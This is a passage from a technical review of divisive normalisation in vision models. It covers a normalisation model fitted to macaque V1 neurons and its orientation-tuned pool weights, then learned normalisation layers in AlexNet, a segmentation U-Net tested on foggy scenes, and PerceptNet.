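Feather and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier experiment, in which they count the full model as the best. The good result for LN is harder to reconcile, because LG and LGG both beat it in 2017. The new comparison relied on visual inspection rather than measured thresholds, and a single pair of distortions tests only one ratio per model. LN could get that ratio roughly right and still be wrong about many other directions. The group proposes an experiment with observers, which would help resolve the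 disagreement. The models are easy to obtain because plenoptic, an open-source package, includes them. Duong (2021) used plenoptic to reproduce eigen-distortions for On-Off and an early layer of VGG16.

Principal distortions can also show how networks differ when nobody can interpret their weights. Across 100 photographs, layers of AlexNet were more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast regions, while layers of ResNet50, a deeper recognition network, were more sensitive to changes in smooth ones. The difference persisted when both networks had trained on images with altered textures. When the comparison included versions trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors), the distortions separated the networks by training method instead of architecture. Because AlexNet and ResNet50 differ in many ways, the distortions can't show which operation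 causes the difference in their behaviour.

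## A divisive normalisation model fitted to neurons in monkey visual cortex

Recordings from single neurons constrain a model's internals more tightly than ratings or detection thresholds do. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) trained a DN model to predict the activity of V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. They found from its pool weights that features with similar orientations suppress each other more than features with different ones. This contradicted the standard account of V1, and it is the clearest case of researchers learning something new by interpreting a DN layer.

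### Recordings and model

The recordings came from an earlier study and cover 166 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw 7,250 greyscale images, made up of 1,450 photographs and four texture-like versions of each. Each image appeared for 60 milliseconds, and the model predicted how many times each neuron fired between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

The model first applies 32 learned filters at every position and sets negative outputs to zero. A DN stage follows:

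$$z_l = \frac{y_l^{\,n_l}}{\sigma_l^{\,n_l} + \sum_k p_{kl}\,\langle y_k^{\,n_k}\rangle}$$

Here $y_l$ is the output of filter $l$ (also called a feature), $\sigma_l$ is its semi-saturation constant, and $p_{kl}$ is the weight with which feature $k$ suppresses feature $l$. The angle brackets denote an average over a 5 × 5 pixel neighbourhood. Training sets the filters, the constants, the exponents and all 1,024 pool weights.

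Each neuron then has its own readout, with a mask that selects a location, a weight for each of the 32 normalised features, and a pointwise output curve. The neurons share everything before the readout, so all 166 help determine one set of pool weights. The 32 features also stand in for the many nearby cells that the electrodes did not record.

### Constraints that keep the weights readable

Because the readout weights cannot be negative and no further layers follow the DN stage, one feature can suppress another only through the divisor. Suppose horizontal stripes suppress a neuron that prefers vertical ones. If negative readout weights were allowed, the model could give the vertical feature a weight of 1 and the horizontal feature a weight of −0.3, and leave the pool weight between them at zero. Someone reading the pool weights would then miss the suppression.

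A penalty during training pushes most readout weights towards zero, so the model predicts each neuron's response from only a few features. Without the penalty, each prediction could combine features with many different preferred orientations, and the features' preferences would reveal little about the neuron's.

Averaging over nearby positions in the divisor keeps the suppression from one orientation roughly steady when the pattern's phase changes. A striped filter responds when the light stripes fall on its excitatory regions and stops responding when the pattern shifts by half a cycle. Without the averaging, the model would need several copies of each filter with different phases, and the suppression would be spread over several pool weights.

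Batch normalisation gives the filter outputs equal variance before rectification removes the negative values. This fixes the scale of the filters, which in a GDN layer can trade off against the pool weights. As in GDN, the readout can still compensate for a change in the overall scale of a feature's constant and pool weights. It is therefore safe to compare contributions within one feature's pool, but not between the pools of different features.

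### How well the models predicted the neurons

A neuron responds differently each time the same image is shown. Burg and colleagues estimated this noise from repeated presentations and scored each model on the remaining, explainable variance, which was only 28.5% of the total for the average neuron. The table shows how much of the explainable variance the models captured on images not used in training.

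| Model | Explainable variance captured | Position between the first and last models |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and readout, no normalisation | 46.6% | 0% |
| DN with equal pool weights for each feature | 48.9% | 41% |
| DN with learned pool weights | 49.6% | 52% |
| Three-layer convolutional network (CNN) | 52.3% | 100% |

Adding the DN stage raised the score by 3.0 points. Equal weights gave a gain of 2.3 points, and learning the individual weights added the other 0.7, a statistically significant difference across the 166 neurons. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing by overall activity, which requires no information about which features suppress which.

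The group's claims about accuracy became more modest over time. Günthner, Cadena and colleagues (2019; Günthner is Burg's former surname) called the model competitive with the best black-box models in a conference abstract, *Learning Divisive Normalization in Primary Visual Cortex*. They concluded that normalisation, rectification and combinations of filters were sufficient to account for the responses. In a 2020 preprint under the same title, Burg, Cadena and colleagues wrote that the model "almost closed the gap". For the 2021 paper, they retrained the CNN with the same optimisation procedure as the DN model, which raised the CNN's score from a previously published 49.8% to 52.3%. They concluded that DN closes about half the gap and that the neurons must also do something else. The finding about orientation stayed the same in all three versions.

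### Reading the pool

To interpret the weights, Burg and colleagues multiplied each one by the average activity, over images and positions, of the feature it applies to, because a large weight on a rarely active feature causes little suppression. They then sorted the features by preferred orientation.

Features oriented less than 45 degrees from the suppressed feature contributed 1.5 times as much to the normalising input as the other features. In bins of 10 degrees, the contribution fell as the difference in orientation grew, and the most similar features contributed 2.3 times as much as the orthogonal ones. The group also compared the shapes of all the filters, including those without a clear orientation. Similar filters contributed 1.9 times as much as dissimilar ones, so a feature's contribution may depend on similarity in general, not just similarity in orientation.

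In the model with equal pool weights, the first of these ratios was 1.1, because the learned filters did not cover all orientations evenly. The baseline for the 1.5 is therefore 1.1 rather than 1. The difference between 1.1 and 1.5 has to come from the weights, since a feature's average activity is the same whichever feature it suppresses.

The trade-off between the pool and the readout also affects the value of 1.5, because the group summed contributions to different features to get it, and a feature with an arbitrarily large scale counts for more in the sum. But the group also plotted each oriented feature separately, where the scale cancels, and most of these features received more suppression from similar orientations.

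The result concerns groups of weights, which are probably easier to determine than single weights. Similar filters tend to be active together in photographs, so shifting suppression from one to the other often has little effect on the model's predictions. This shift would alter two entries in the matrix but hardly affect the total for similar orientations, which may be one reason the interpretation succeeded.

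The learned exponents averaged 1.61. Most were above 1, which increases the advantage of the most active features over weaker ones. The exceptions were mainly for filters without a preferred orientation.

### Checks against a false reading

Because the result of training depends on the random starting weights, the group trained the DN model 1,000 times, varying both these weights and the penalty strengths, and kept the ten models that best predicted a separate validation set. In all ten, filters with similar orientations contributed more to each other's normalisation. The group chose the threshold for counting a filter as oriented by looking at the models ranked 11 to 20, so they could not adjust it to improve the result in the top ten.

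They also repeated a classic physiology experiment on the fitted models. For each neuron, they searched for the striped patch that produced the largest predicted response, added a second patch at right angles, and varied the contrast of both. In the DN model, the second patch reduced the response by at least 10% in about half of the neurons. The model without normalisation showed almost no suppression. The two models differ by only 3 points of explainable variance, so a small difference in average accuracy can accompany a large difference in behaviour, as it did with the masking error in Model A.

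The CNN also learned this suppression, but in fewer neurons. The group suggests that the CNN's deeper layers approximate division. However, the CNN has no explicit normalisation pool, and its readout weights can be negative, so the suppression could arise in the second layer, the third layer or the readout. A researcher can measure the suppression in the CNN's output but has no single matrix to inspect. The recordings contain no responses to these crossed patches, so we do not know whether the CNN or the DN model is closer to the true number of suppressed neurons.

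Another possible error involves the surround, the region outside a cell's receptive field. Stimuli there can suppress the cell without exciting it, and earlier experiments had shown that this suppression depends on orientation. If some of it had leaked into the data, the model could have attributed it to the receptive field. The group tested this in two ways:

- They showed the model gratings of increasing size. A grating that filled the whole image reduced the response by an average of only 1.6% from its peak.
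- They let the pool extend over a wider area, up to 1.34 degrees of the visual field. Accuracy fell, and the pool weights stayed concentrated near the centre.

A final check tested whether the neurons used all the features. If no neuron used a feature, its pool weights could have taken any values without affecting the predictions. The average readout weight was similar across features, with a standard deviation of one fifth of the mean.

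### What changes in the account of V1

In Heeger's 1992 model and most later ones, all nearby cells contribute equally to normalisation within the receptive field, whatever their preferred orientation. Burg and colleagues keep Heeger's explanation of cross-orientation suppression, since orthogonal features still belong to the normalisation pool, but in their model similar features contribute more.

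Experiments with gratings could easily miss the difference, because a mask with a similar orientation excites the cell as well as suppressing it. If a cell has a numerator of 4 and a denominator of 10, its response is 0.40. An orthogonal mask adds 1 to the denominator, and the response falls to 0.36. A similar mask adds 2.3 to the denominator but also adds 1 to the numerator, and the response rises to 0.41. Someone who looked only at the responses might conclude that the orthogonal mask suppresses the cell more.

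Earlier work had hinted at the new rule. Burg and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppression was mostly independent of orientation, but three of fourteen cells were suppressed more by similar masks. A later study found that a tuned pool improved its model only marginally, and it reached no conclusion. Much of this work was on cats, so a difference between species could also explain part of the disagreement.

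Other kinds of evidence support tuned normalisation. In mice, inhibitory cells connect to most of their neighbours, but most strongly to those that share their visual preferences. In humans, *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) found that the classical model could not account for the relative strength of brain responses to straight and curved contours, and proposed a surround tuned to orientation. This result concerns the surround, which Burg and colleagues tried to exclude, so it supports tuned normalisation in general more than their specific finding.

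In *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1*, two monkeys looked for a small striped target on a larger striped background while the experimenters imaged activity across V1. At first, the response to the target was strongest when the target and background had the same orientation. The pattern reversed around 65 to 130 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, depending on the contrast and the spatial scale of the analysis. A divisive normalisation model reproduced both phases only when its divisor was tuned to orientation and arrived later than the excitation.

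Burg and colleagues counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds, which overlaps with the early phase. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since the imaging study used much larger backgrounds and measured whole populations of cells. But a model with a single spike count per image cannot show whether its pool weights apply throughout the response or average over two phases with different suppression.

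### How far the reading extends

The model predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of 32 normalised features, so a pool weight describes suppression between two features, not between two recorded neurons. In this model, two neurons with the same preferences must also have the same normalisation. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, start from the observation that normalisation strength varies widely between neurons in higher visual areas. If V1 neurons vary in the same way, a shared pool would average over important differences.

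The images had full contrast over only the central 1 degree and faded out by 2 degrees, so the model could learn little about the surround. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, estimated the pool's size in people, which gives an idea of how much of it such small images might leave out. They asked seven people to detect a small grating on masks of different sizes, at 5 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Larger masks made detection harder up to a certain size. The fitted pool was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.65 degrees for stripes at one cycle per degree, and it shrank in proportion as the stripes became finer.

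If monkey neurons had pools like these, an area 1 degree across would cover only about a quarter of the pool at one cycle per degree, but 99% of it at four cycles per degree. The model might then describe normalisation well for cells that prefer fine patterns and poorly for cells that prefer coarse ones. The comparison is rough because the monkeys' receptive fields were 1 to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze, and in people, the size of the mask made no difference at the centre itself. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports the responses of 453 V1 neurons to larger images, 6.7 degrees across. A DN model fitted to such data could also learn weights for the surround.

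Hassan and colleagues also tested whether their experiment could determine the parameters. They simulated 100 data sets from the fitted model, refitted the model to each, and recovered the six pool sizes with average errors of 1.7% to 3.3%. It would be useful to test the V1 model in a similar way, by simulating neurons with equal pool weights, fitting the full DN model to them, and checking whether the ratio for similar orientations stays near 1.1. The agreement between the ten best models shows that training finds the pattern reliably, but a bias in the method could produce the same agreement.

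Even a correct reading would not show that the cortex performs division. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, trained a network to reconstruct photographs from the activity of a few units at a time. Expanding their equation for the activity $s_i$ of one unit gives

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} \propto a_i^T x - \sum_j (a_i^T a_j)\,s_j - H(s_i)$$

where $x$ is the image, $a_i$ is the pattern that unit $i$ represents, and $H$ regulates the unit's own activity. The term $a_i^T a_j$ measures how much two patterns overlap, so units with similar patterns inhibit each other most. The inhibition is subtractive, yet with a suitable $H$ the responses level off at high contrast as they do under DN. A DN model fitted to this network might therefore find a tuned pool even though the network has no divisor.

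### Better predictions and other ways to read a model

Newer models predict the same 166 neurons more accurately without an explicit DN stage. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) captured 56% of the explainable variance with two convolutional layers, and adding two more layers did not help. The DN model is more than 6 percentage points behind this result, compared with a gap of 2.7 points in the original study.

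Du and colleagues then gave each neuron its own small network. The networks shared 16 first-layer filters, which look like the striped and centre-surround filters of standard vision models, but each had a separate second layer. On average, a monkey neuron needed only 7 second-layer features, and accuracy stayed at 56%. A reader can list these features, find the images that activate each one, and see from the sign of its weight whether it excites or inhibits the neuron. The group found that, in these networks, responses to different samples of the same texture become similar mostly in the final readout.

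These networks are small, but they do not measure suppression between orientations, which Burg and colleagues asked about. Inhibition can occur inside the second layer or in the readout, and the second-layer features differ from neuron to neuron, so the networks have no common matrix in which to compare suppression between orientations. The DN model is less accurate but has a parameter for this suppression.

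Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, reached a similar balance for V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They compressed a model with 60 million parameters into models with about 12,000 each, 5,000 times fewer, at comparable accuracy. In their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, the large model explained 60% of the noise-corrected variance and the compact models 55%. A typical compact model had 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

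When the group trained a small network directly on the neural recordings, it captured only 11% of the variance. They obtained the compact models by using the large model to predict responses to 12 million images, training the small network on those predictions, and then removing filters that contributed little. A simple description of a neuron may therefore exist even when direct training fails to find it. The DN model's lower accuracy could partly reflect the same difficulty, although nobody has tested this by training the DN model on a larger network's predictions.

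Cowley and colleagues also tested their models on real neurons. Images chosen or designed to excite a compact model produced about 2.4 to 2.5 times the average response in the corresponding V4 neuron. Burg and colleagues ran their crossed-patch experiment only on the fitted models. Repeating it on the recorded cells would have tested the normalisation directly.

*Letting the neural code speak (2026)* uses deep networks as stand-ins for 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons, and describes in ordinary language what each neuron responds to rather than interpreting the weights. Such a description can cover a neuron's preferences but leave out how other cells suppress it.

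## Divisive normalisation inside recognition and segmentation networks

Burg and colleagues trained their DN layer to predict the responses of recorded neurons, but most networks with learned DN are trained only to perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Researchers who build these networks mainly want to know whether DN improves performance on the task. Some have also studied what DN does inside the network, by measuring populations of responses or by feeding artificial inputs to a single layer.

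### Suppression along a line in AlexNet

Miller, Chung and Miller (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, added learned DN after the ReLU in all five of AlexNet's convolutional layers. They arranged each layer's channels in a line and made the suppression between two channels an exponential function of the distance between them. In the notation of the plain DN equation, the simplest pool of this kind gives

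$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\beta + A\sum_j e^{-|i-j|/\lambda}\,x_j}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are positions on the line, $A$ is the strength of suppression and $\lambda$ is the distance over which it fades. If $\lambda$ is 3, a channel's immediate neighbour has 72% of the weight that the channel has on itself, and a channel ten places away has 4%.

Two numbers then describe the whole matrix. The five convolutional layers of the original AlexNet have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, so unrestricted pools would need 435,200 weights in total, whereas one line per layer needs ten numbers.

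The line also removes most of the freedom that makes GDN weights ambiguous. Rescaling individual channels multiplies each pool weight by $c_i/c_j$, which breaks the exponential pattern unless all the factors are equal, in which case $A$ and $\lambda$ don't change. $A$ still means little on its own, because doubling $A$ and $\beta$ together halves every response, which the next layer can undo. Neither change affects $\lambda$, so it is much safer to interpret than a single GDN weight.

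$\lambda$ only describes how far suppression reaches along the line. Positions on the line have no meaning before training, and the filters are learned with the pool already in place, so interpreting the layer also requires checking which features ended up next to each other. A line may be a poor fit for some sets of features. Orientation is circular, and filters also differ in spatial frequency and colour, so features that are similar in different ways cannot all be neighbours.

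### Accuracy, sparsity and category manifolds

Adding DN improved AlexNet whether the network otherwise used batch normalisation, group normalisation (which computes its statistics over groups of channels) or no normalisation. The gains were generally 1 to 2 percentage points on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. DN followed by batch normalisation worked best.

Gains of this size are weak evidence that the learned shape of the pool matters. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* reports that retraining AlexNet without its original, fixed normalisation lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 55.71%. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but a pool with no learned weights changed accuracy by a similar amount.

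Miller and colleagues also measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is zero when all units in a layer are equally active and approaches 1 when a few units account for nearly all the activity. For four units with activities of 0, 0, 0 and 4, it is 0.75. DN layers raised the index, whereas the standard normalisations lowered it in the layers where they were applied. Dividing every response by the same number would leave the index unchanged, so something else must have caused the rise, such as divisors that differ between units.

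Activity in the final layer was least sparse without normalisation, sparser with DN alone, and sparser still with DN and the standard normalisations combined. It was sparsest with the standard normalisations alone, even though these made activity less sparse where they acted.

Another analysis measured the capacity and average dimension of category manifolds. A category's manifold is the set of a layer's responses to all the images in that category, and capacity is the number of categories per unit that a linear classifier can separate into two arbitrary groups. In early layers, both DN and the standard normalisations lowered capacity and raised dimension. In later layers, networks with larger accuracy gains tended to have higher capacity and lower dimension, though only roughly. These measures help to describe how the better networks organise categories, but many different normalisation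 pools could produce the same change.

DN also changed the first-layer filters, giving them more power at short wavelengths (fine detail) than those in a network without normalisation. Adding DN to batch or group normalisation increased power at medium wavelengths instead. Because the filters differ, the same pool weight could connect different features in different networks.

*Brain-inspired weighted normalization for CNN image classification* reports that normalisation with trainable weights outperformed other kinds of normalisation on three image sets, with a larger advantage in shallow networks. The paper suggests that the layer helps by making the distribution of responses closer to a bell curve.

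*Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs* combines division within each feature with learned linear inhibition and excitation between features. In a self-supervised network, the layer encouraged contrast-invariant tuning, in which a unit keeps the same preferences as contrast changes. With the layer, a different network classified images more accurately and learned from fewer examples. But one feature can suppress another through the linear connections and later layers, so the divisive weights alone would not show how much suppression there is. Burg and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing suppression between features only through the divisor.

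### Street scenes in fog and darkness

In segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022), in *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, added DN to a U-Net, a network whose encoder reduces an image to a small set of features and whose decoder expands them back to full size. The pool covers all the channels in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood:

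$$y_i(p) = \frac{x_i(p)}{\beta_i + \sum_j\sum_d \gamma_{ij}(d)\,|x_j(p+d)|}$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image and $d$ runs over the nine positions in the neighbourhood. Training sets the constants and the pool weights. The group fixed the exponents at 1, which made training more stable.

Placing one DN layer at the start of each of four encoder blocks raised the number of parameters from 2,749,902 to 2,798,482, according to Hernández Cámara's doctoral thesis, *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision* (2025). The increase exactly matches layers with 3, 16, 32 and 64 channels, which would have 48,465 pool weights and 115 constants in total. Each unit in the last layer would then have 576 weights in its pool. The DN layers add only 1.8% to the network's parameters, but that is still far too many to interpret one at a time.

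DN should help in fog because fog lowers contrast, which reduces both a filter's drive and the activity of its neighbours. If the drive is 10, the weighted pool activity is 20 and the constant is 1, the response is 10/21, or 0.48. If fog reduces the drive and the pool activity to a fifth, the response becomes 2/5, or 0.40, which is 84% of its original value. With a constant of 100, the unit would keep 23% of its response, hardly more than the 20% a linear unit would keep. The benefit therefore depends on the learned constant being small enough.

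In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2025) tested the networks on a wider range of scenes and averaged the results over ten training runs. They scored predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Cityscapes contains real daytime street scenes, and its foggy versions add simulated fog.

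| Test images | Clear training, no DN | Clear training, DN | Clear and foggy training, no DN | Clear and foggy training, DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cityscapes, light fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cityscapes, medium fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cityscapes, heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Real streets at night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
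| CARLA, a driving simulator | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GTA-V, a video game | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

DN improved every score. The group mostly reports the gains as percentages, which makes the benefit look much larger in difficult scenes, with a gain of 20.8% at night and 2.7% in clear weather. Part of that contrast comes from the low night-time baseline. The absolute gain at night was 0.05, the same as in light fog. DN also raised the score by 0.06 on both the darkest and the brightest GTA-V images, a gain of 13.0% for the darkest and 9.8% for the brightest.

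Training on foggy images helped much more than DN did in heavy fog, raising the score from 0.40 to 0.77. It helped more than DN even at night. But DN needs no examples of the new condition, and it could still add a lot when the test images were very different from the training set, as in CARLA.

The group also varied the brightness and contrast of 100 Cityscapes images. Networks trained on real scenes gained most from DN when both were low. Networks trained on CARLA, whose images have higher contrast, gained most at higher brightness and contrast. DN thus seems to help most when the input is weaker than the training images.

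The position of the layers mattered too. In the 2022 experiments, a single DN layer applied to the red, green and blue inputs left the clear-weather score at 0.73, lowered the scores in light and medium fog, and raised the score only in heavy fog. Four layers improved all the scores. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues explain that fog mainly changes texture, so division works best after filters have picked out edges and patterns. They show this for two channels in the second DN layer, one tuned to vertical edges and one to horizontal, where distant edges that almost vanish from the input in fog reappear in the output.

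These experiments compare networks with and without DN, so they don't show whether an ordinary layer of the same size would have done as well. This is worth testing because residual blocks outperformed GDN in image compression.

### Measuring invariance

To explain the gains, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured how much each network's prediction changed when they altered the image. They computed the IoU between the predictions for the original and altered images, without using the correct labels. In heavy fog, the IoU was 0.478 without DN and 0.609 with it. When they reduced the light–dark contrast to 60%, it was 0.649 without DN and 0.786 with it. The IoU was higher with DN for all fourteen changes they list, though by only 0.002 for reduced colour contrast.

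The group interprets the overlap as evidence of more stable internal representations, but it compares only final predictions. A network that labelled every pixel "road" would have perfect overlap, and two networks with equally stable encoders could differ because of their decoders. Overlap is also closely related to accuracy, because a network that segments both the clear and the foggy image correctly must produce matching predictions. The measurements show that the outputs of the DN networks are more stable, but the cause could lie in any layer.

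### Injecting activity into neighbouring units

The group tested each of the four DN layers of a trained network directly with 3 × 3 patches. They varied the centre value, set the eight surrounding values to zero, half or the maximum, and plotted the centre's response. The response levelled off as the centre became more active, and a more active surround lowered it.

Both effects follow from the formula. If all the channels receive the same patch, with $x$ at the centre and $s$ around it, one unit's response is

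$$y = \frac{x}{\beta + Gx + Ss}$$

where $G$ is the total of its pool weights at the centre and $S$ is the total for the surround. As long as both totals are positive, the curve must level off, and raising $s$ must lower it. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that the analytical expression predicts this behaviour.

The probe is still useful because the formula does not determine the size of the effects. The table gives the response to a fully active centre for two hypothetical layers with the same pool weights, $G = 0.5$ and $S = 2$.

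| Surround activity | Constant of 1 | Constant of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| Reduction from first to last row | 57% | 16% |

The probe shows that the U-Net's trained normalisation layers are substantially nonlinear, unlike the brightness stage of Model A, which ended up almost linear. It also shows that the nonlinearity is stronger in deeper layers, which the group attributes to a falling ratio of the constants to the pool weights.

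That ratio is the closest these papers come to interpreting the learned parameters, but it is an incomplete measure of normalisation strength, which also depends on how active the pool is and how many units it contains. A unit in the first DN layer has 27 pool weights and one in the fourth has 576, so total suppression could grow with depth even if the typical weight and constant stayed the same.

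Hernández Cámara finds it interesting that training gave initially random weights the characteristic behaviour of divisive normalisation. But any positive random weights would produce curves of this general kind. Running the same probe on untrained layers would show how much training contributed.

The probe also reduces the 576 weights of each unit in the last layer to two totals, so a unit suppressed equally by every feature could have the same curves as one suppressed almost entirely by vertical edges. Injecting activity into one channel at a time would show which features suppress each unit. Using activity levels recorded from street scenes would also help, because a patch that drives every channel to its maximum may never occur in a real image.

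### Comparing the U-Net with human vision

The thesis also tests whether the U-Net with DN reproduces ten well-known properties of human vision. It measures responses at the end of the encoder and judges them by their general shape. The network clearly reproduced one property, the levelling off of responses as contrast rises. It partly reproduced four and failed on the other five, including contrast sensitivity. People see medium-width bars best, but the network was most sensitive to fine patterns.

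Masking barely depended on whether the pattern and background had similar orientations. Burg and colleagues did find a tuned pool, and the U-Net's pool weights were also free to become tuned. Such tuning may not help with segmenting street scenes. However, masking was measured at the end of the encoder, several convolutions after the early DN layers, so the pools in those layers could be tuned without the measurements showing it.

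In a test of colour discrimination, the choice of training images mattered more than DN. Hernández Cámara trained networks with and without DN on street scenes, underwater photographs and greyscale pictures of pets. He then measured how far he could tint the lighting in the test images before the segmentation score fell by 5%, which gave a tolerance region for each network. For people, the colours that look the same as a given colour form an ellipse. The networks trained on street scenes had tolerance regions closest to this ellipse, and DN made a modest but statistically significant improvement only in these networks. The three image sets differ in their objects as well as their colours, so the advantage of the street scenes may not be due to colour alone.

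### A V1 front end and learned inhibition

Another approach is to start a recognition network with a model of V1 and train the later layers as usual. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added DN to such a front end to make VOneNetDN. It kept 99% of the standard network's accuracy on clean images and improved accuracy on corrupted images by 18% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40% to about 47%. This comparison appears to include the benefit of the whole front end, so it does not isolate the effect of division.

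Cirincione and colleagues also compared the front end with recordings from primate V1. Adding DN improved the match for responses to contrast and to surround stimuli, but not for every property they tested. We would expect both improvements from the formula. They support using DN in the model but don't show that particular pool weights are correct.

*Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (March 2026) studies networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. One group of inhibitory units subtracts from the excitatory activity, and another divides it. The networks classify small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, each with a random brightness shift. The excitatory weights learn from the classification task, while the inhibitory weights learn from a separate loss that pushes the excitatory activity toward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,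 as in layer normalisation.

The inhibitory units learned to normalise activity, yet the networks still classified less accurately than networks with built-in layer normalisation. The difference lay in the error signals that training sends backwards. Ignoring a small constant, layer normalisation changes the error $\delta_i$ of unit $i$ to

$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_i - \bar\delta - \hat z_i\,\overline{\delta\hat z}\right)$$

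where $\hat z_i$ is the unit's normalised activity, $\sigma$ is the spread of activity before normalisation, and bars denote averages over the layer. Subtracting the average error $\bar\delta$ was enough to recover the accuracy of layer normalisation. Applying only the division by $\sigma$, or only the last term, had little effect.

This task favours subtraction because the disturbance adds the same amount to nearly every pixel. The authors caution that other tasks may differ. But the result offers another possible explanation for gains like those in AlexNet. A normalising layer can improve accuracy by changing how the other weights learn, even if the division itself contributes little after training.

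The study checks activity statistics and the direction of weight updates, but does not interpret the learned divisive weights. These would be hard to interpret individually. Each divisive unit passes activity from the previous layer to the excitatory units, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the divisors unchanged. A reader would have to multiply the two sets of weights together to find how strongly each earlier unit contributes to each divisor.

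### From effects to weights

Most of the evidence from these networks concerns performance, output stability or the statistics of whole layers. It is good reason to use DN in some networks, especially when test images differ from training images, but it reveals little about which features suppress each other.

The U-Net would be a practical network in which to test this, because its second DN layer appears to have only 16 channels, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues have already identified one that responds to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones. A researcher could calculate each channel's average contribution to the pool and sort the contributions by orientation, as Burg and colleagues did for V1. Retraining the network with equal pool weights would then test whether any pattern matters for segmentation. In the V1 model, most of the gain came from dividing by overall activity,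 and the same could be true of the U-Net.

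## PerceptNet and its version with constrained layers

Every layer of PerceptNet, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people, has a planned role, unlike the U-Net's DN layers. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2019), in *PerceptNet*, ordered the layers to follow the visual pathway from the retina through the LGN to V1, but let training set all the weights. Two of them later helped build a version whose layers can only perform their planned operations. Comparing the two networks helps to separate two causes of unreadable weights: too much freedom in the layers and too little information in the training goal.

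### The original network

PerceptNet alternates linear steps with GDN layers. The first GDN layer works on each colour channel separately and can learn to compress high luminances, as the retina does. The next step mixes red, green and blue, so it can learn opponent channels for brightness, red against green, and yellow against blue. A second GDN layer can learn to compensate for tinted light. Two sets of spatial filters follow, each with its own GDN layer. Hepburn and colleagues intended the first set to become centre-surround filters, like those of the LGN, and the second to become oriented filters, like those of V1.

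PerceptNet was trained on 1,428 distorted pictures from TID2008 to maximise the Pearson correlation between its distances and people's ratings. On 272 other pictures from the database, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for an AlexNet trained the same way. AlexNet did better on TID2013, which includes distortions that neither network had seen, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.90 for PerceptNet. PerceptNet has about 36,300 parameters and AlexNet has 24.7 million.

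To see what the network had learned, Hepburn and colleagues found the two output channels that changed most when transmission errors damaged a picture. Both preferred medium spatial frequencies, where human contrast sensitivity is highest. In Hepburn's slides for *PerceptNet*, two different channels changed most when the contrast was altered. These plots cover only a few channels, selected for their response to a particular distortion, and do not show the pool weights. The slides list "more robust visualisations of the filters" among possible improvements.

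*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026) tested PerceptNet more widely, on ten well-known properties of human vision. After the colour-mixing step, one channel responded to all wavelengths, as a brightness channel should, but with two peaks. Another behaved like an opponent channel, and the third was almost insensitive. By the last layer, colour information had spread across all the filters. The network was most sensitive to medium-width brightness patterns, as people are. Unlike people, who are most sensitive to broad colour patterns, it was also most sensitive to medium-width ones. It also differed from people in responding more to yellow-blue patterns than to brightness patterns.

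It reproduced masking less well than Model A did. A stronger background increased the response to a medium-frequency pattern instead of reducing it, and backgrounds almost at right angles to a pattern suppressed it more than parallel ones did. Responses also grew in proportion to contrast, or faster, whereas human responses level off. So a network with four DN layers and a correlation of 0.9 with ratings can lack masking and saturation, the two effects that DN was invented to explain.

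### Filters generated from a few numbers

Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric Enhancement of PerceptNet*, replaced PerceptNet's free layers with parametric ones, whose weights come from a formula with a few meaningful numbers. They revised the paper in 2025 as *Parametric PerceptNet*. A centre-surround filter, for example, follows the formula

$$G(r) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{K^2}\,e^{-r^2/2(K\sigma)^2}\right]$$

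where $r$ is the distance from the centre, $\sigma$ is the width of the centre and $K$ is how many times wider the surround is. Training adjusts $\sigma$ and $K$ rather than the individual weights. At each step, the program generates the filter from the current numbers, measures the error and passes the gradient back to those numbers. This makes training slower, but the finished network runs at normal speed because its filters no longer change.

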